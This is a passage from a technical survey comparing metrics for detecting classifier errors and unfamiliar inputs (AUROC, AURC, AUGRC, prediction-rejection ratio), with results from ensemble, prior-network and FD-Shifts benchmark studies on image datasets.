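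The false-positive rate at 95% detection, often written FPR95, is the share of correct predictions flagged when the threshold is loose enough to flag 95% of the errors. It is about 90% for X, because reaching that threshold means going through nine-tenths of the random part of the ranking, and about 45% for Y. The metric describes a threshold someone might use, but it doesn't measure performance at any other. With 50 errors, the result depends only on where the 48th falls in the ranking. A third score that put 45 errors at the top and scattered the other five at random through the rest would get about 50%, slightly worse than Y.

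### The risk-coverage curve and AURC

When the loss counts errors, the loss-rejection curve is usually called the risk-coverage curve. It plots the error rate among accepted predictions (selective risk) against the share of predictions accepted (coverage), and AURC is the area under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random.

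With X, the error rate among accepted predictions is about 2.6% at nearly every coverage, so the AURC is 0.026. With Y, the error rate is zero until the system accepts more than half of the predictions and then rises to 5%, which gives an AURC of 0.015.

| Measure | X | Y | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.76 | Y, barely |
| AUPR | 0.56 | 0.10 | X |
| False-positive rate at 95% detection | 90% | 45% | Y |
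| AURC | 0.026 | 0.015 | Y |
| Errors caught in 50 reviews | 26 | 5 | X |
| Errors caught in 500 reviews | 37 | 50 | Y |

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows how much each error contributes to AURC. An error has weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions that are no more confident than the error. This is the large-sample form of the weights in Hofman and colleagues' proof. The weight is near zero for an error among the least confident predictions, 0.69 for one in the middle, and 4.6 for one at the edge of the most confident 1%. AURC therefore penalises confident errors severely. It also falls when the classifier makes fewer errors, even if the ranking gets no better. It does not account for harm, and *UtilityBench* proves that two systems with equal AURC can differ in the harm their errors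 cause.

Published AURC values are not always comparable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) starts the curve at one accepted prediction and divides the area by the width of the coverage range, which gives slightly larger values than the full-range definition. According to the same paper, pooling the results of several test folds can also give an AURC appreciably different from the mean of the folds' separate AURCs.

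### Why classifiers are hard to compare

X and Y rank the same predictions, so their AUROCs measure performance on the same detection problem. When two scores come from different classifiers, the detection problems differ because each classifier gets different inputs wrong. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* and conclude that researchers cannot compare such AUROCs directly between models. Direct comparison is possible in many OOD detection tasks, because the same inputs count as unfamiliar for every model.

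A worse classifier can get a better AUROC if its extra errors are easy to detect. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* with a network trained on CIFAR-10. Out of 10,000 test predictions, they made the 300 correct ones with the lowest confidence wrong and changed nothing else. The altered network is no better than the original at any threshold.

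| | Original network | 300 extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| AUROC | 93.7% | 98.1% |
| AUPR | 43.4% | 91.6% |

AURC, where lower is better, rose by 38% and was the only one of their three area metrics that showed the damage. Ding and colleagues therefore proposed it as the main metric. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) made the same recommendation in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They argue that methods such as dropout change the classifier itself, so an evaluation has to credit errors prevented as well as errors detected.

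*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) defends AUROC. It argues that if a network assigns higher uncertainty to all its errors than to any correct prediction, users can avoid every error, which makes its uncertainty estimation better whatever its accuracy. It also reports that AUROC and accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.03 across 523 ImageNet classifiers, and that the model with the highest AUROC was fourth in accuracy. AUROC therefore does not systematically favour inaccurate models, but a correlation near zero can't show that any particular pair of models is comparable, and most method papers compare just a few.

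An ensemble and a single network are such a pair. If the ensemble's remaining errors are harder to detect, its AUROC could be lower than the single network's even though the system as a whole is safer.

### Error rates and the prediction-rejection ratio

AUPR is also hard to compare between networks with different error rates. A random ranking has a precision equal to the error rate at every threshold, so its AUPR equals the error rate too. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, the AUPR for detecting errors was 48% on handwritten digits, 43% on CIFAR-10 and 62% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 network had the worst AUROC of the three but the best AUPR, because it was wrong 21% of the time.

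*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) compares single networks with an ensemble of 100 on CIFAR-10. The single networks had a higher AUPR (48.2% against 43.9%) but also a higher error rate (8.0% against 6.2%). The paper acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a higher AUPR comes from better detection or from more errors.

They used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead. It is based on a hypothetical human who receives the predictions, most doubtful first, and always gives the right answer. The rejection curve plots the errors that remain, as a share of all predictions, against the share passed to the human. A useless score gives a straight line down to zero. The curve for a perfect score reaches zero once the human has seen as many predictions as there were errors. The PRR is the area between the useless line and the score's own curve, divided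 by the area between the useless line and the perfect curve, so a perfect score gets 1 and a useless one gets 0. The ensemble did better by this measure, with 86.8% against 84.6%.

Malinin and colleagues describe the ratio as independent of classification performance. It does remove the effect of the error rate, but no more than AUROC already does. With error rate e, the two areas are e(1 − e)(AUROC − ½) and e(1 − e)/2, so

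PRR = 2 × AUROC − 1

The ratio is therefore AUROC on a different scale, and it is 0.50 for X and 0.53 for Y. It also has the same problem as AUROC when the classifiers differ. For Ding and colleagues' network, the ratio would have risen from 87% to 96% when they added the errors.

Within one ensemble the error rate is fixed, so AUPR is a fair way to compare scores, and here Malinin and colleagues provide the like-for-like test that the claim about epistemic uncertainty needs. They ranked the same ensemble's predictions by three scores. The AUPRs, in percent, were:

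| Dataset | Averaged top-class probability | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.9 | 41.1 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 64.0 | 57.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 76.5 | 74.8 | 71.8 |

Mutual information came last each time, under both AUPR and AURC, which emphasise opposite ends of the ranking. Hofman and colleagues' forest experiments used AURC, which penalises scores that, like X, pick out some errors very sharply but miss the ambiguous ones. If disagreement follows that pattern, mutual information could still have done well under AUPR, and their result alone did not rule this out.

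### The criticism of AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC is the wrong average. Three of the four researchers who had recommended it in *A Call to Reflect* are among the authors. They set five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

- It should reflect both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
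- Improving either one while the other stays fixed should improve the metric.
- Its measure of ranking quality should be as easy to interpret as AUROC, which counts wrongly ordered pairs.
- It should work with any confidence score.
- It should work with any measure of error, not only right or wrong.

In their assessment, AURC fails the second and third. They give a toy example with 20 predictions in which accuracy and AUROC both get worse but AURC improves. The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, where they compared predictive entropy from dropout passes with a score learned during training. The learned score came with a more accurate classifier and a better ranking, but the entropy had the better AURC. The classifier behind the learned score made 446 errors, and a handful of very confident ones accounted for the difference in AURC. Those images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the metric may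 partly be measuring mistakes in the dataset. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates* also found that a network's most confident errors were on mislabelled or ambiguous images.

Moving one of Y's 50 errors to the most confident position reproduces the effect, raising AURC by nearly half, from 0.015 to 0.022.

Traub and colleagues trace the problem to the denominator. Selective risk divides the accepted errors by the number of accepted predictions, which is the right figure for someone about to rely on a prediction that the system has accepted. To judge a system before any threshold is set, they divide by the number of all predictions instead and call the result generalized risk. Its average over all coverages is the AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. It is the same area as the one under Malinin and colleagues' rejection curve. For an accuracy a,

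AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

This metric is the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, the first is wrong and has the lower doubt score, so lower values are better. Moving Y's one error to the most confident position raises it by only 6%. It also correctly rises for Ding and colleagues' altered network, from 0.0039 to 0.0043.

The criticism of the weights is partly right, because with 1,000 predictions, about 39% of the weight on the most confident error comes from coverages of 1% or less. At those coverages the system would reject at least 99% of its inputs, and no car would operate like that. But some extra weight on confident errors seems reasonable if safety is the aim, because no practical amount of review will catch them. The third requirement rules out any such extra weight by making AUROC's equal treatment of pairs the ideal.

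In this formula, a is fixed when two scores rank the same classifier's predictions, so AUGRC depends only on AUROC. AUGRC is 0.0131 for X and 0.0125 for Y, again nearly a tie. It is therefore useful for comparing whole systems, such as an ensemble and a single network, but it adds nothing to AUROC when comparing an ensemble's mutual information with its top-class probability.

Traub and colleagues tested 13 scores on six datasets, and the best three changed on five of the six when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. The choice of metric made no such difference to the comparison that matters here. On the ordinary test images of all six datasets, the averaged top-class probability from dropout passes ranked above a score that the paper calls mutual information, by both metrics. (One of its tables labels that row expected entropy, so it is unclear which of the two they computed.)

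AURC has remained in use. Zhou and colleagues cite the criticism but keep the metric. They focus on estimating it well from limited data, and show that the usual estimates are biased but converge on the true value as the sample grows. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) compares two selective-prediction methods by both metrics and reaches the same conclusions with each. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to systems with two scores, evaluated on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. This version uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, so it gives an optimistic bound on what such a system could achieve.

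### The miss rate at one threshold

A deployed system runs with one threshold, and a safety engineer needs to know how many errors get past it. None of the areas under the curves gives that number. With a budget of 50 reviews per 1,000 predictions, X misses about 24 of the 50 errors (48%) and Y misses 45 (90%).

Some recent papers also report results at particular operating points. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage alongside AUROC and AURC. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, sets a threshold to meet a target risk and then checks on held-out data that the risk stays within the target. The check needs separate data because a threshold tuned on one set of errors tends to look better on that set than on new ones.

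The number of errors in the test limits how precisely an engineer can estimate a score's miss rate. If a score misses 5 of 50 errors, the estimated miss rate is 10%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 22%. If it misses none of the 50, the true rate could be as high as 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, an engineer would need 299 errors and a score that missed none of them. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time makes that many errors in about 6,000 labelled predictions, while one that is wrong 0.1% of the time needs about 300,000. Counting only hazardous errors would require even more predictions.

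These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is rarely true of camera data. Fifty misclassified frames may show the same three or four pedestrians, in which case the real uncertainty is much wider than the formula gives.

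## Spotting errors compared with spotting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually evaluate error detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection with the same metric, AUROC, but the scoring method that performs best on one task can perform worst on the other.

The road images A, B and C from the earlier example show how this happens. Suppose that the ambiguous image A and the easy image C are familiar, and that B, on which the ensemble's members disagree, is unfamiliar. Entropy and top-class probability rank A as most doubtful, while mutual information ranks B first and ties A and C. If the ensemble is wrong on 45% of images like A and 1% of images like C, the AUROCs depend on how many familiar images are ambiguous:

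| Familiar images like A | Errors: entropy or top-class probability | Errors: mutual information | OOD: entropy or top-class probability | OOD: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 81% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In this example, mutual information can't separate A from C, which makes it useless for finding errors but perfect for OOD detection. Entropy finds most errors but also ranks every ambiguous familiar image above the unfamiliar one. Members of real ensembles disagree about some familiar images and agree about some unfamiliar ones, so how far this pattern holds has to be tested.

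### Dropout ensembles on small images

In 2018, Malinin and Gales tested the same models on both tasks. They trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN) and CIFAR-10, and used Monte Carlo dropout to turn each network into an ensemble. The unfamiliar images included handwritten characters from many alphabets (Omniglot), photographs of scenes (LSUN) and photographs of objects in 200 classes (TinyImageNet). The table gives AUROCs in percent for the dropout ensembles.

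| Trained on | Task | Averaged top-class probability | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Own errors | 92.5 | 92.0 | 90.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | OOD: SVHN | 89.6 | 90.6 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | OOD: CIFAR-100 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | OOD: LSUN | 89.1 | 90.9 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | OOD: TinyImageNet | 87.6 | 89.2 | 86.9 |
| SVHN | Own errors | 92.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
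| SVHN | OOD: CIFAR-10 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 96.3 |
| SVHN | OOD: LSUN | 95.9 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| SVHN | OOD: TinyImageNet | 96.3 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| MNIST | Own errors | 97.2 | 97.2 | 96.9 |
| MNIST | OOD: Omniglot | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.3 |

Mutual information was never the best score for detecting errors. It trailed only slightly in AUROC but by more in AUPR, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. On CIFAR-10 its AUPR was 37.6%, against 48.4% for the averaged top-class probability. On SVHN the two scores tied in AUROC, but mutual information's AUPR was 40.4%, against 46.4%.

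Mutual information does not always beat entropy at OOD detection, even though it is supposed to suit that task. When the ensemble had learned CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images were house numbers, mutual information did 6.9 points worse than entropy. When Malinin and Gales swapped the two datasets, it did 0.3 points better.

Malinin and Gales attribute the poor results on CIFAR-10 to the difficulty of making an ensemble disagree in the right places. In theory, the members should agree near the training data and diverge away from it, but ordinary dropout training doesn't guarantee this. If all the random passes agree that a house number is a ship, mutual information is low however unfamiliar the image is.

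Whether entropy or top-class probability worked better also depended on the task. On CIFAR-10, top-class probability was half a point better at spotting errors, while entropy was 1.0 to 1.8 points better at spotting inputs from each of the four unfamiliar datasets. Malinin and Gales point out that top-class probability relates directly to the predicted class, while entropy reflects the whole distribution. When the classifier gets a familiar image wrong, it has often confused two classes, such as cat and dog. With an unfamiliar image, it may instead spread a little probability over many classes, which raises entropy even if the top class keeps a fair share. On SVHN, however, entropy was slightly better at spotting errors.

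These results also separate the effect of using an ensemble from the effect of the scoring formula. For the SVHN network facing CIFAR-10 images, the single network's max-softmax score had an AUROC of 92.5%. Averaging dropout passes and keeping the same formula raised this to 95.6%, and switching to mutual information raised it to 96.3%. Averaging therefore accounted for 3.1 points of the 3.8-point gain over the single network. For the CIFAR-10 network facing SVHN images, the ensemble's mutual information had an AUROC of 83.7%, compared with 90.1% for the single network, despite requiring extra passes.

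### Noise in the familiar data

Malinin and Gales thought their image sets were too clean to show what measures of spread could add, because the classes are distinct and few familiar images are ambiguous. They therefore added random noise to the digit images in both training and testing. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 3, enough to obscure most of a digit.

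Noise lowered the AUROC of entropy for detecting Omniglot characters from 98.8% to 58.4%, not much better than guessing, and that of mutual information from 99.3% to 79.1%. Mutual information was already slightly ahead on clean images, so the noise widened its lead here rather than reversing the order. The entropy figures are uncertain, because the results table lists identical values for the single network and the dropout ensemble, while the paper elsewhere gives 99.2% for the ensemble's entropy on clean images. The ensemble's entries may be a copy of the single network's.

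This works the same way as the A, B and C example. Predictive entropy is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information. On clean digits, expected entropy is close to zero for nearly every familiar image, so high predictive entropy usually means that something is wrong with the input. A network trained on noisy digits learns that many of them could be several different numbers, so it gives flat probabilities to familiar images. Unfamiliar characters also get flat probabilities, so predictive entropy overlaps between the two groups. Subtracting expected entropy removes the part raised by noise and leaves mutual information. If the ensemble members have all learned the same ambiguity, mutual information stays low for familiar images and is higher for unfamiliar images on which the members disagree.

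Entropy might work well as an OOD score for a road-scene classifier trained mostly on clear daytime images. If half of the training images showed fog or darkness, entropy would flag ordinary foggy images as readily as new kinds of object. These flags would make unfamiliar objects harder to detect but would still help detect errors, because the classifier is probably wrong more often in fog. Subtracting the ambiguity caused by fog or darkness would remove the signal that error detection needs.

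The subtraction is imperfect, since mutual information also lost 20 points. Expected entropy is only the ensemble's estimate of ambiguity, and predictions for noisy digits can also vary between dropout passes.

Malinin and Gales also illustrated the mechanism on synthetic data, with three clusters of points as the classes. When the clusters were far apart, entropy was high only at the borders between classes and away from the training data. When the clusters overlapped, entropy was high both in the overlap and far from the data, so a threshold on entropy could not separate familiar from unfamiliar points. A measure of spread stayed low across the training region, including the overlap.

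### A hundred networks on harder datasets

The 2018 ensembles came from dropout, so their members shared most of their weights. A year later, Malinin and colleagues trained 100 separate networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which gives a better estimate of disagreement. The previous section gave their results for error detection, where mutual information came last on all three datasets. For OOD detection with the same ensembles, the AUROCs in percent were:

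| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Single network, total uncertainty | Ensemble, total uncertainty | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.3 | 94.5 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.9 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.6 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 70.5 | 76.6 | 81.7 |
| TinyImageNet | LSUN | 67.5 | 69.7 | 69.3 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 78.8 |

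The ranking of scores reverses most clearly on CIFAR-100, where the OOD results alone would have led an engineer to choose the worst score for detecting errors. Mutual information was 5 to 6 points better than total uncertainty at detecting unfamiliar images, but for detecting errors by the same 100 networks, its AUPR was nearly 10 points below that of the averaged top-class probability.

On CIFAR-10 the two scores detected OOD inputs almost equally well. The gaps of 0.1 and 0.4 points mean little, because there was only one ensemble per dataset and so no way to estimate how much the results would vary. Malinin and colleagues expect the scores to perform almost equally wherever the familiar data have little aleatoric uncertainty, because total uncertainty then consists mostly of disagreement within the ensemble. They say all three image datasets have little aleatoric uncertainty, which fits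 the CIFAR-10 result but not the wide gap on CIFAR-100.

The members' own entropies may explain the gap. The CIFAR-100 ensemble misclassified 26% of its test images, compared with 6% on CIFAR-10. When networks can't easily distinguish two kinds of tree, each may split its probability between them, even if a botanist could easily label the photograph. This raises expected entropy, which depends on the networks' predictions and not on how ambiguous the image is. Familiar images then have high total entropy, as noisy digits do, so subtracting expected entropy helps separate them from unfamiliar ones.

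A high error rate alone does not give mutual information an advantage over total uncertainty in spotting unfamiliar images. The TinyImageNet ensemble was wrong on 37% of its test images, yet mutual information did no better than total uncertainty when the unfamiliar images came from LSUN, and both scored below 70%. For mutual information to do better, the ensemble's members must also disagree more on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones, and whether they do depends on the images.

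Running an ensemble of 100 networks on each image takes far too much computation for a car. Malinin and colleagues therefore trained one network to reproduce both the average and the spread of the ensemble's predictions. Trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN, this single network had an AUROC of 83.8% with its own version of mutual information, compared with 75.6% for an ordinary single network and 88.4% for the full ensemble. On an artificial dataset of three spiral arms, a network trained in the same way had low mutual information in places far from the data, where it should have been high. Malinin and colleagues fixed this by also training the network on the ensemble's predictions for a ring of distant points.

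### Training on examples of unfamiliar images

Another approach is to show the classifier some unfamiliar images during training. Malinin and Gales did this in 2018 with what they call a prior network. It replaces the ensemble with a single network that outputs a whole distribution over possible class probabilities, known as a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution has one positive number for each class, which the network computes from that class's logit:

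α(k) = e^(logit of class k)

α₀ = Σₖ α(k)

predicted probability of class k = α(k)/α₀

The predicted probabilities are exactly those of softmax, and the new quantity, α₀, sets how tightly the distribution clusters around them. With two classes, the α values (1, 1) and (500, 500) both predict 50% for each class. With (1, 1), every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the mutual information is 0.193 nats. With (500, 500), nearly all the weight lies close to 50% and the mutual information is about 0.0005 nats. An ordinary network never learns a meaningful α₀, because adding the same amount to every logit changes α₀ without changing the predictions or the training loss.

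Malinin and Gales trained the prior network to give a sharp distribution around the right class for familiar images and a flat one for a separate set of unfamiliar images. For the CIFAR-10 network, the unfamiliar set was CIFAR-100. They then tested it on other datasets, where it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 98.1% using top-class probability and 98.2% using mutual information, compared with 90.1% for an ordinary network. On LSUN and TinyImageNet, all the scores were also within half a point of one another, so the choice of measure matters little once a network has been trained to be uncertain about unfamiliar images.

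The training improved the detection of house numbers by eight points but brought no clear gain in detecting the network's own errors. Malinin and Gales write that the prior network consistently outperformed the other models at error detection, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 92.2%, slightly below the ordinary network's 92.4%. Its AUPR was higher, at 52.7% against 48.7%, though it also made more errors (8.5% against 8.0%), which by itself raises AUPR.

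In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, a prior network detected both LSUN and TinyImageNet with an AUROC of 95.7%, higher than the 100-network ensemble. It was worse at detecting errors, with a prediction-rejection ratio of 82.0%. That corresponds to an AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 92.3% for the ordinary network and 93.4% for the ensemble. Small differences are hard to interpret because the models make different errors, but these figures give no evidence that better OOD detection brings better error detection.

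The choice of unfamiliar training images also limits what a prior network can detect. For the TinyImageNet version, Malinin and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The network then separated CIFAR-100 from familiar images with an AUROC of 100.0%, probably because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are so similar. On LSUN, its AUROC was 63.7% with total uncertainty and 59.5% with mutual information, both worse than the ordinary network's 67.5%. Malinin and colleagues describe their choice of unfamiliar training images as generally inappropriate for this dataset. A car maker would have the same difficulty because it can't collect examples of all the objects it hasn't anticipated.

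Prior networks also produced the strangest result in the noise test. With noisy digits, the AUROC of mutual information fell to 22.3%, so it usually ranked the familiar digits as more uncertain than the Omniglot characters. The AUROC of differential entropy, another measure of how spread out the distribution is, stayed at 99.8%. Differential entropy is highest for a flat distribution, whereas Wimmer and colleagues showed that mutual information is highest when the weight is concentrated near certainty for one class or another. If noisy digits produced distributions concentrated in this way and unfamiliar characters produced flat ones, the two measures would rank them in opposite orders, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

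### Newer comparisons of epistemic measures

Hofman and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with a more modern network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They obtained ensembles in three ways: five separately trained networks, dropout before the last layer, and a Laplace approximation. For each test they drew 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images, and they averaged the results of three runs. The AUROCs in percent for the three epistemic measures were:

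| Unfamiliar images | Ensemble | Log loss (mutual information) | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Five networks | 86.0 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 82.9 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 84.5 | 83.6 | 80.8 |
| Places365 | Five networks | 85.6 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Places365 | Dropout | 83.7 | 82.8 | 71.4 |
| Places365 | Laplace | 86.3 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| SVHN | Five networks | 87.2 | 86.8 | 77.6 |
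| SVHN | Dropout | 83.5 | 83.0 | 70.1 |
| SVHN | Laplace | 86.5 | 85.6 | 82.6 |

Mutual information came first in every row. Its lead over the Brier measure was only 0.4 to 1.3 points, and for the five networks tested on SVHN it was smaller than the variation between runs. The zero-one measure was much worse. Hofman and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet and on photographs of food, and they report that mutual information again did best. The datasets in these tests included ImageNet-O, a small set of difficult images.

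Hofman and colleagues conclude that mutual information performs best for OOD detection. Their table supports a narrower conclusion, because it compares mutual information only with other epistemic measures. It leaves out predictive entropy and averaged top-class probability, the main alternatives in 2018 and 2019. In the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, entropy was clearly better than mutual information with dropout and about equal to it with 100 networks. The result helps in choosing among measures of disagreement, but it doesn't show whether disagreement is a better OOD score than total uncertainty.

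The zero-one measure did badly because it is zero whenever all the members predict the same class, however much their probabilities differ. Suppose five networks predict different classes on 60% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. All the other images score zero, so the measure can't rank them, and its AUROC could not exceed 79% even if it ranked the images with nonzero scores perfectly. Mutual information has far fewer ties because it also uses differences in confidence between members that predict the same class. Hofman and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the log loss penalises overconfident predictions.

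The comparison reverses for errors. In the forest experiments, the zero-one epistemic measure ranked errors better than mutual information did on both datasets. The models differ as well as the task, since these are random forests on tabular data rather than image networks, but the reversal has a plausible explanation. Disagreement about the top class bears directly on whether the prediction is right, while disagreement about whether that class has a probability of 80% or 99% is weaker evidence of an error.

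Hofman and colleagues tried a third task, active learning, in which a system chooses the unlabelled examples that a person should label next, so that it reaches good accuracy with few labels. They trained small networks with dropout on handwritten digits and on medical images of tissue and blood cells, and selecting examples with the zero-one measure required the fewest labels. They reason that a system learns little from an example if all plausible models already agree on its label. An epistemic measure is therefore the natural choice for active learning, but a different epistemic measure did best at OOD detection.

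Their proof about ordering inputs by expected loss applies to selective prediction, and there is no equivalent for OOD detection. For a known pair of distributions, the ranking with the best AUROC orders inputs by the ratio of their probability under the unfamiliar distribution to their probability under the familiar one. This ratio changes with the choice of unfamiliar images, so no fixed formula applied to class probabilities can be best for every test. Hofman and colleagues also warn against treating the success of mutual information as universal. They note that OOD results depend on whether the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones, whether they contain new classes, and whether they are natural photographs or artificial distortions.

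### Whether OOD tests ask the right question

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested a wide range of uncertainty estimates on electronic health records, using clinically realistic groups of patients as the unfamiliar inputs. Almost all of the methods failed to identify those patients convincingly, and the results partly contradicted earlier findings. One likely reason is that a patient from a group missing from the training data can still have an ordinary age, pulse and blood pressure. Networks trained to predict an outcome from such values would tend to agree about that patient, and their prediction may be right.

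Image benchmarks are usually easier, because house numbers and frogs differ in thousands of pixels. This is also part of the reason that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar images at all. Pearce and colleagues argue that a trained network filters for the features that separate its classes, and most unfamiliar images contain few of them. They found that softmax confidence fails mainly because some unfamiliar images overlap with familiar ones in the network's last layer, and that extrapolation far beyond the training data matters less. A formula that uses only that network's outputs can't undo the overlap. An ensemble might, if images that overlap with familiar ones in one member are distinct from them in another.

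Hofman and colleagues cite a more fundamental objection by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many common methods measure a substitute for unfamiliarity. Uncertainty scores measure doubt about which label to choose, not whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. In Li and colleagues' example, a classifier for cats and dogs is given an image of an aeroplane, and it can be confident if the image happens to contain a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. They argue that larger models, better epistemic estimates and training on example outliers do not remove the mismatch, because training a classifier to separate cats from dogs does not require it to learn what else exists.

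The objection applies to both familiar and unfamiliar images. A familiar image on the border between two classes gets a high doubt score, as with image A and the noisy digits. An unfamiliar image can get a low doubt score because every network responds to the same misleading feature. Mutual information corrects the first error if the networks have learned the same ambiguity, but it can't correct the second, because the networks agree. The 2018 result for house numbers is consistent with this, since mutual information was higher for a familiar CIFAR-10 image than for a house number in about one pair out of six.

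Hofman and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They keep OOD detection as a test but describe their finding as specific to the kinds of unfamiliarity in their benchmarks. The methods also have a practical defence, because a substitute can be useful without being correct in principle. An AUROC of 95% on house numbers is useful if the system will receive house numbers. But engineers want an OOD detector mainly for inputs they did not foresee, and a benchmark can contain only inputs that someone thought to include.

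A detector that perfectly solved Li and colleagues' problem, deciding where an image came from, would flag the harmless snow-covered road in the first section's table and miss the half-hidden pedestrian. Doubt about the label is the wrong quantity for that task, but it is close to the right one for deciding whether a prediction is wrong. Strong OOD detection by mutual information is therefore weak evidence that it will catch dangerous mistakes, and relying on that evidence on CIFAR-100 would have meant choosing the wrong score.

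## Detecting errors across many kinds of shift

A deployed classifier receives a mix of familiar, altered and new inputs, and safety depends on whether its outputs are correct. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the trained classes still apply, as when fog covers the road. In a *new-class shift*, the inputs belong to no trained class, so a classifier trained to output only "clear" or "person" can't label a fallen tree correctly.

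An OOD detector should flag both the fog and the tree, but an error detector should flag only the images that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not they are familiar.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, illustrate the difference with a photograph of an ostrich. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, labelled it correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and still did so with 98% confidence after they zoomed in. Before the zoom, the max-softmax score and three scores designed for OOD detection all rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of a set of images from new classes. After the zoom, that share fell to 95% for max-softmax, 84% for one of the OOD scores and about 61% for the other two. The OOD scores responded to a real change in the image, but a system that rejected the zoomed image would have lost a correct answer.

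### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to test error detection across this range of inputs. They object that researchers often propose OOD detectors to catch a classifier's failures but never test whether the detectors do so. For the benchmark, they train classifiers on six image datasets and test each one on familiar images and several kinds of shift.

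| Dataset | Familiar images | Covariate shifts | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | House numbers | None | Withheld digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, 10 classes | Corruptions | CIFAR-100, SVHN, TinyImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs, 100 classes | Corruptions, unseen sub-classes | CIFAR-10, SVHN, TinyImageNet |
| iWildCam | Animals photographed by automatic cameras | Other camera locations | Withheld animals |
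| BREEDS | Broad ImageNet categories | Unseen sub-classes | None |
| CAMELYON | Tissue slides, with or without tumour | Slides from other hospitals | None |

The corruptions are 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, each at five strengths. An unseen sub-class is a new variety of a known category, such as a dog breed missing from the training images. In the new-class tests, every new-class image counts as an error. Jaeger and colleagues removed misclassified familiar images from these tests to keep the focus on the new classes, so the tests measure how well a score separates new-class images from correctly classified familiar ones.

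For a single network, the benchmark includes the max-softmax score, predictive entropy and the largest logit. For an ensemble of 50 dropout passes, it includes the averaged top-class probability, predictive entropy, expected entropy, mutual information and the largest averaged logit. Three other methods train the network to produce its own confidence score. The classifiers are convolutional networks, the standard design for images before 2020, and a vision transformer, a newer design. Jaeger and colleagues started with a transformer already trained on ImageNet and adapted it to each dataset. With the transformer, they also tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training classes.

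The main metric is AURC, and most results are averages over five training runs.

### Mutual information against averaged softmax

The table gives the convolutional networks' AURC multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better. The last three columns come from the same dropout ensemble.

| Test | Single network, max-softmax | Averaged top-class probability | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
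| CIFAR-10, familiar | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.49 | 5.71 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 88.2 |
| CAMELYON, other hospitals | 143 | 151 | 151 | 164 |
| iWildCam, new animals | 217 | 180 | 175 | 218 |
| CIFAR-100 with SVHN | 533 | 546 | 544 | 535 |
| CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet | 321 | 318 | 308 | 302 |

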